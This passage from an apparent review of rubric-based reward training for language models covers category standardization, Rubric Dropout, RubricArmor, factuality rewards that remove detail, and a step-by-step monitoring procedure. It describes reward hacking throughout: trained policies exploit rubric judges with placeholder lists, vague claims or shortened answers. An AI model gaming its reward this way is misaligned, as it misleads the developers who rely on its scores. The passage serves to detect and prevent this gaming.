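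Their remedy standardizes the scores within each category, as GRPO does with total rewards, before averaging them, so every category has equal influence. Late in training, the average score on Arena-Hard, a test of chat answers, was 72.5 with this method and 67.4 without it. At the last checkpoint, the answers were also 13% shorter.

Averaging the category scores without standardizing them lowered the result to 64.8. Xia and colleagues explain that categories with widely varying scores then dominate the average.

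The method requires someone to define the categories and a model to sort every criterion into them. It also discards differences in weight between categories, so style would count as much as patient safety. On medical rubrics, where the weights were already more even, it gained only 1.9 points.

To account for categories missing from the rubric, Xia and colleagues add the score from a general preference model, which predicts which answer people would prefer, after subtracting whatever the rubric categories already explain. This raised the Arena-Hard average to 79.6, but the preference model alone reached 77.1. They tested the combination only on chat because they had no ready-made preference model for medicine or science.

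### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) hides a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns credit only some of the time. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable.

To measure the effect, they graded answers to separate test questions every 20 training steps with both the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. In ordinary training on medical questions, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge rose to 72%. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell about 22 points from its peak. Answers late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

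| Qwen3-8B, graded by the stronger judge | Peak | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical, about half hidden | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half hidden | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In both subjects, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given better results than the average late in training with dropout. But finding that peak requires a stronger judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

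Dropout itself needs no extra judge calls. Hiding 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than hiding none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. Giving more weight to the criteria on which the sampled answers differed most did even worse, with a late medical average of 27.0.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria check for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested hiding similar criteria together, which improved the results further. Neither version can add a criterion that was missing from the original set.

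### RubricArmor

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing or vague criteria before training begins. Their system, RubricArmor, works in rounds:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that should satisfy the whole rubric despite a serious fault.
2. The rubric judge confirms that the answer earns full marks, and a separate quality judge confirms the fault.
3. A repairing model revises the rubric.
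4. The system keeps the revision only if the faulty answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the change.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the capital, so the repaired rubric also checks the location.

The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing a faulty answer. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some leads were small.

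RubricArmor needs up to seven rounds of model calls for every rubric, run once before training. If the quality judge wrongly calls something a fault, the system may write that mistake into the rubric. The tests did not track individual categories during training, so they offer only indirect evidence that RubricArmor prevents failures from shifting between categories.

### When factuality training removes detail

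Rubrics that mostly check whether content is present tend to make answers longer, but rewards for factual accuracy can make them shorter. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave an answer 1 point if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise, and deducted up to 0.2 for giving little information.

That deduction is too small to keep short answers from outscoring detailed ones. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others. A five-claim answer passes 77% of the time and scores 0.57 on average after the full deduction. A 14-claim answer with no deduction passes 49% of the time and scores 0.49 on average.

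The table shows results from three runs. The last column multiplies the number of claims by the share that were correct.

| Model and test | Claims per answer | Correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, questions about a document | 14.2 → 6.2 | 85.2% → 95.4% | 12.1 → 5.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 16.6 → 5.2 | 28.7% → 52.2% | 4.8 → 2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore, reasoning summary also checked | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |

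In the first two runs, readers received roughly half as many correct claims. In the third, they received more, although the answers still contained half as many claims. A fall in the number of claims is therefore worth investigating but is not always a loss.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to restore detail. When they rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, the number of claims did not noticeably increase. Rewarding the number of claims directly did increase it, but gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer tests.

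Factuality training can also lead models to add irrelevant facts to their answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding only the share of correct claims raised that share by 24.7 percentage points and made answers more detailed, but judges preferred the new answers to the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding a reward for relevance raised this preference rate to 54.4% and kept almost all of the gain in accuracy. With a much heavier reward for detail, the preference rate fell to 45.7%.

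Vagueness is harder to detect than a change in length. "Takes methotrexate regularly" is a supported claim, and a checker would score it higher than a wrong dose, but a doctor can't learn from it how much the patient takes or how often.

### A monitoring procedure

1. **Test the reward before training.** Edit a few hundred of the untrained model's answers and see how the reward changes. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the ordinary reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about a point, which gives an idea of the noise. This test costs a few judge calls per answer and no training.

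2. **Reserve some categories for monitoring.** Annotate them but never reward them. For clinic summaries, good choices are vague statements, buried instructions and omissions of facts outside the required list. If the developer later adds one of these categories to the reward, another should take its place. Reserving a category leaves the policy without direct training on it, so anything that could seriously harm a patient belongs in the reward as well.

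3. **Annotate the same prompts before and after training.** Report the number of errors in every category, average length, the number of claims and the number of correct claims. The made-up figures below show why percentages are not enough.

| Per 100 summaries | Rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | Yes | 30 | 10 |
| Unsupported claims | Yes | 50 | 20 |
| Important omissions | No | 60 | 130 |
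| Vague statements | No | 20 | 45 |
| All claims | No | 2,000 | 1,100 |

The share of faulty claims falls from 4% to 2.7%, but total errors rise from 160 to 205 and correct claims fall from 1,920 to 1,070. When lengths differ this much, it also helps to compare how much information each model gives at the same level of accuracy, as *Factuality on Demand* (2026) does.

4. **Compare answers without the scheme.** Readers should see the old and new answers in random order, choose one and explain why. Model judges are cheaper, but one is not enough. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained science model in 1.2% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. People should settle disagreements like this.

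5. **Check early and often.** In a repeat of the medical training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8. A stronger judge can grade a fixed sample of about 300 prompts every 20 to 25 steps, which costs far less than grading every training answer. Developers should keep the model from each check so that they can return to the best one.

6. **Check the judge if it changes during training.** Shan and Shao suggest having it regrade a fixed set of answers and calculating 1 minus the correlation with its original grades. A rising value means that the judge is applying the criteria differently. Nobody has yet validated this measure, and it can't detect a policy exploiting a judge that stays the same.
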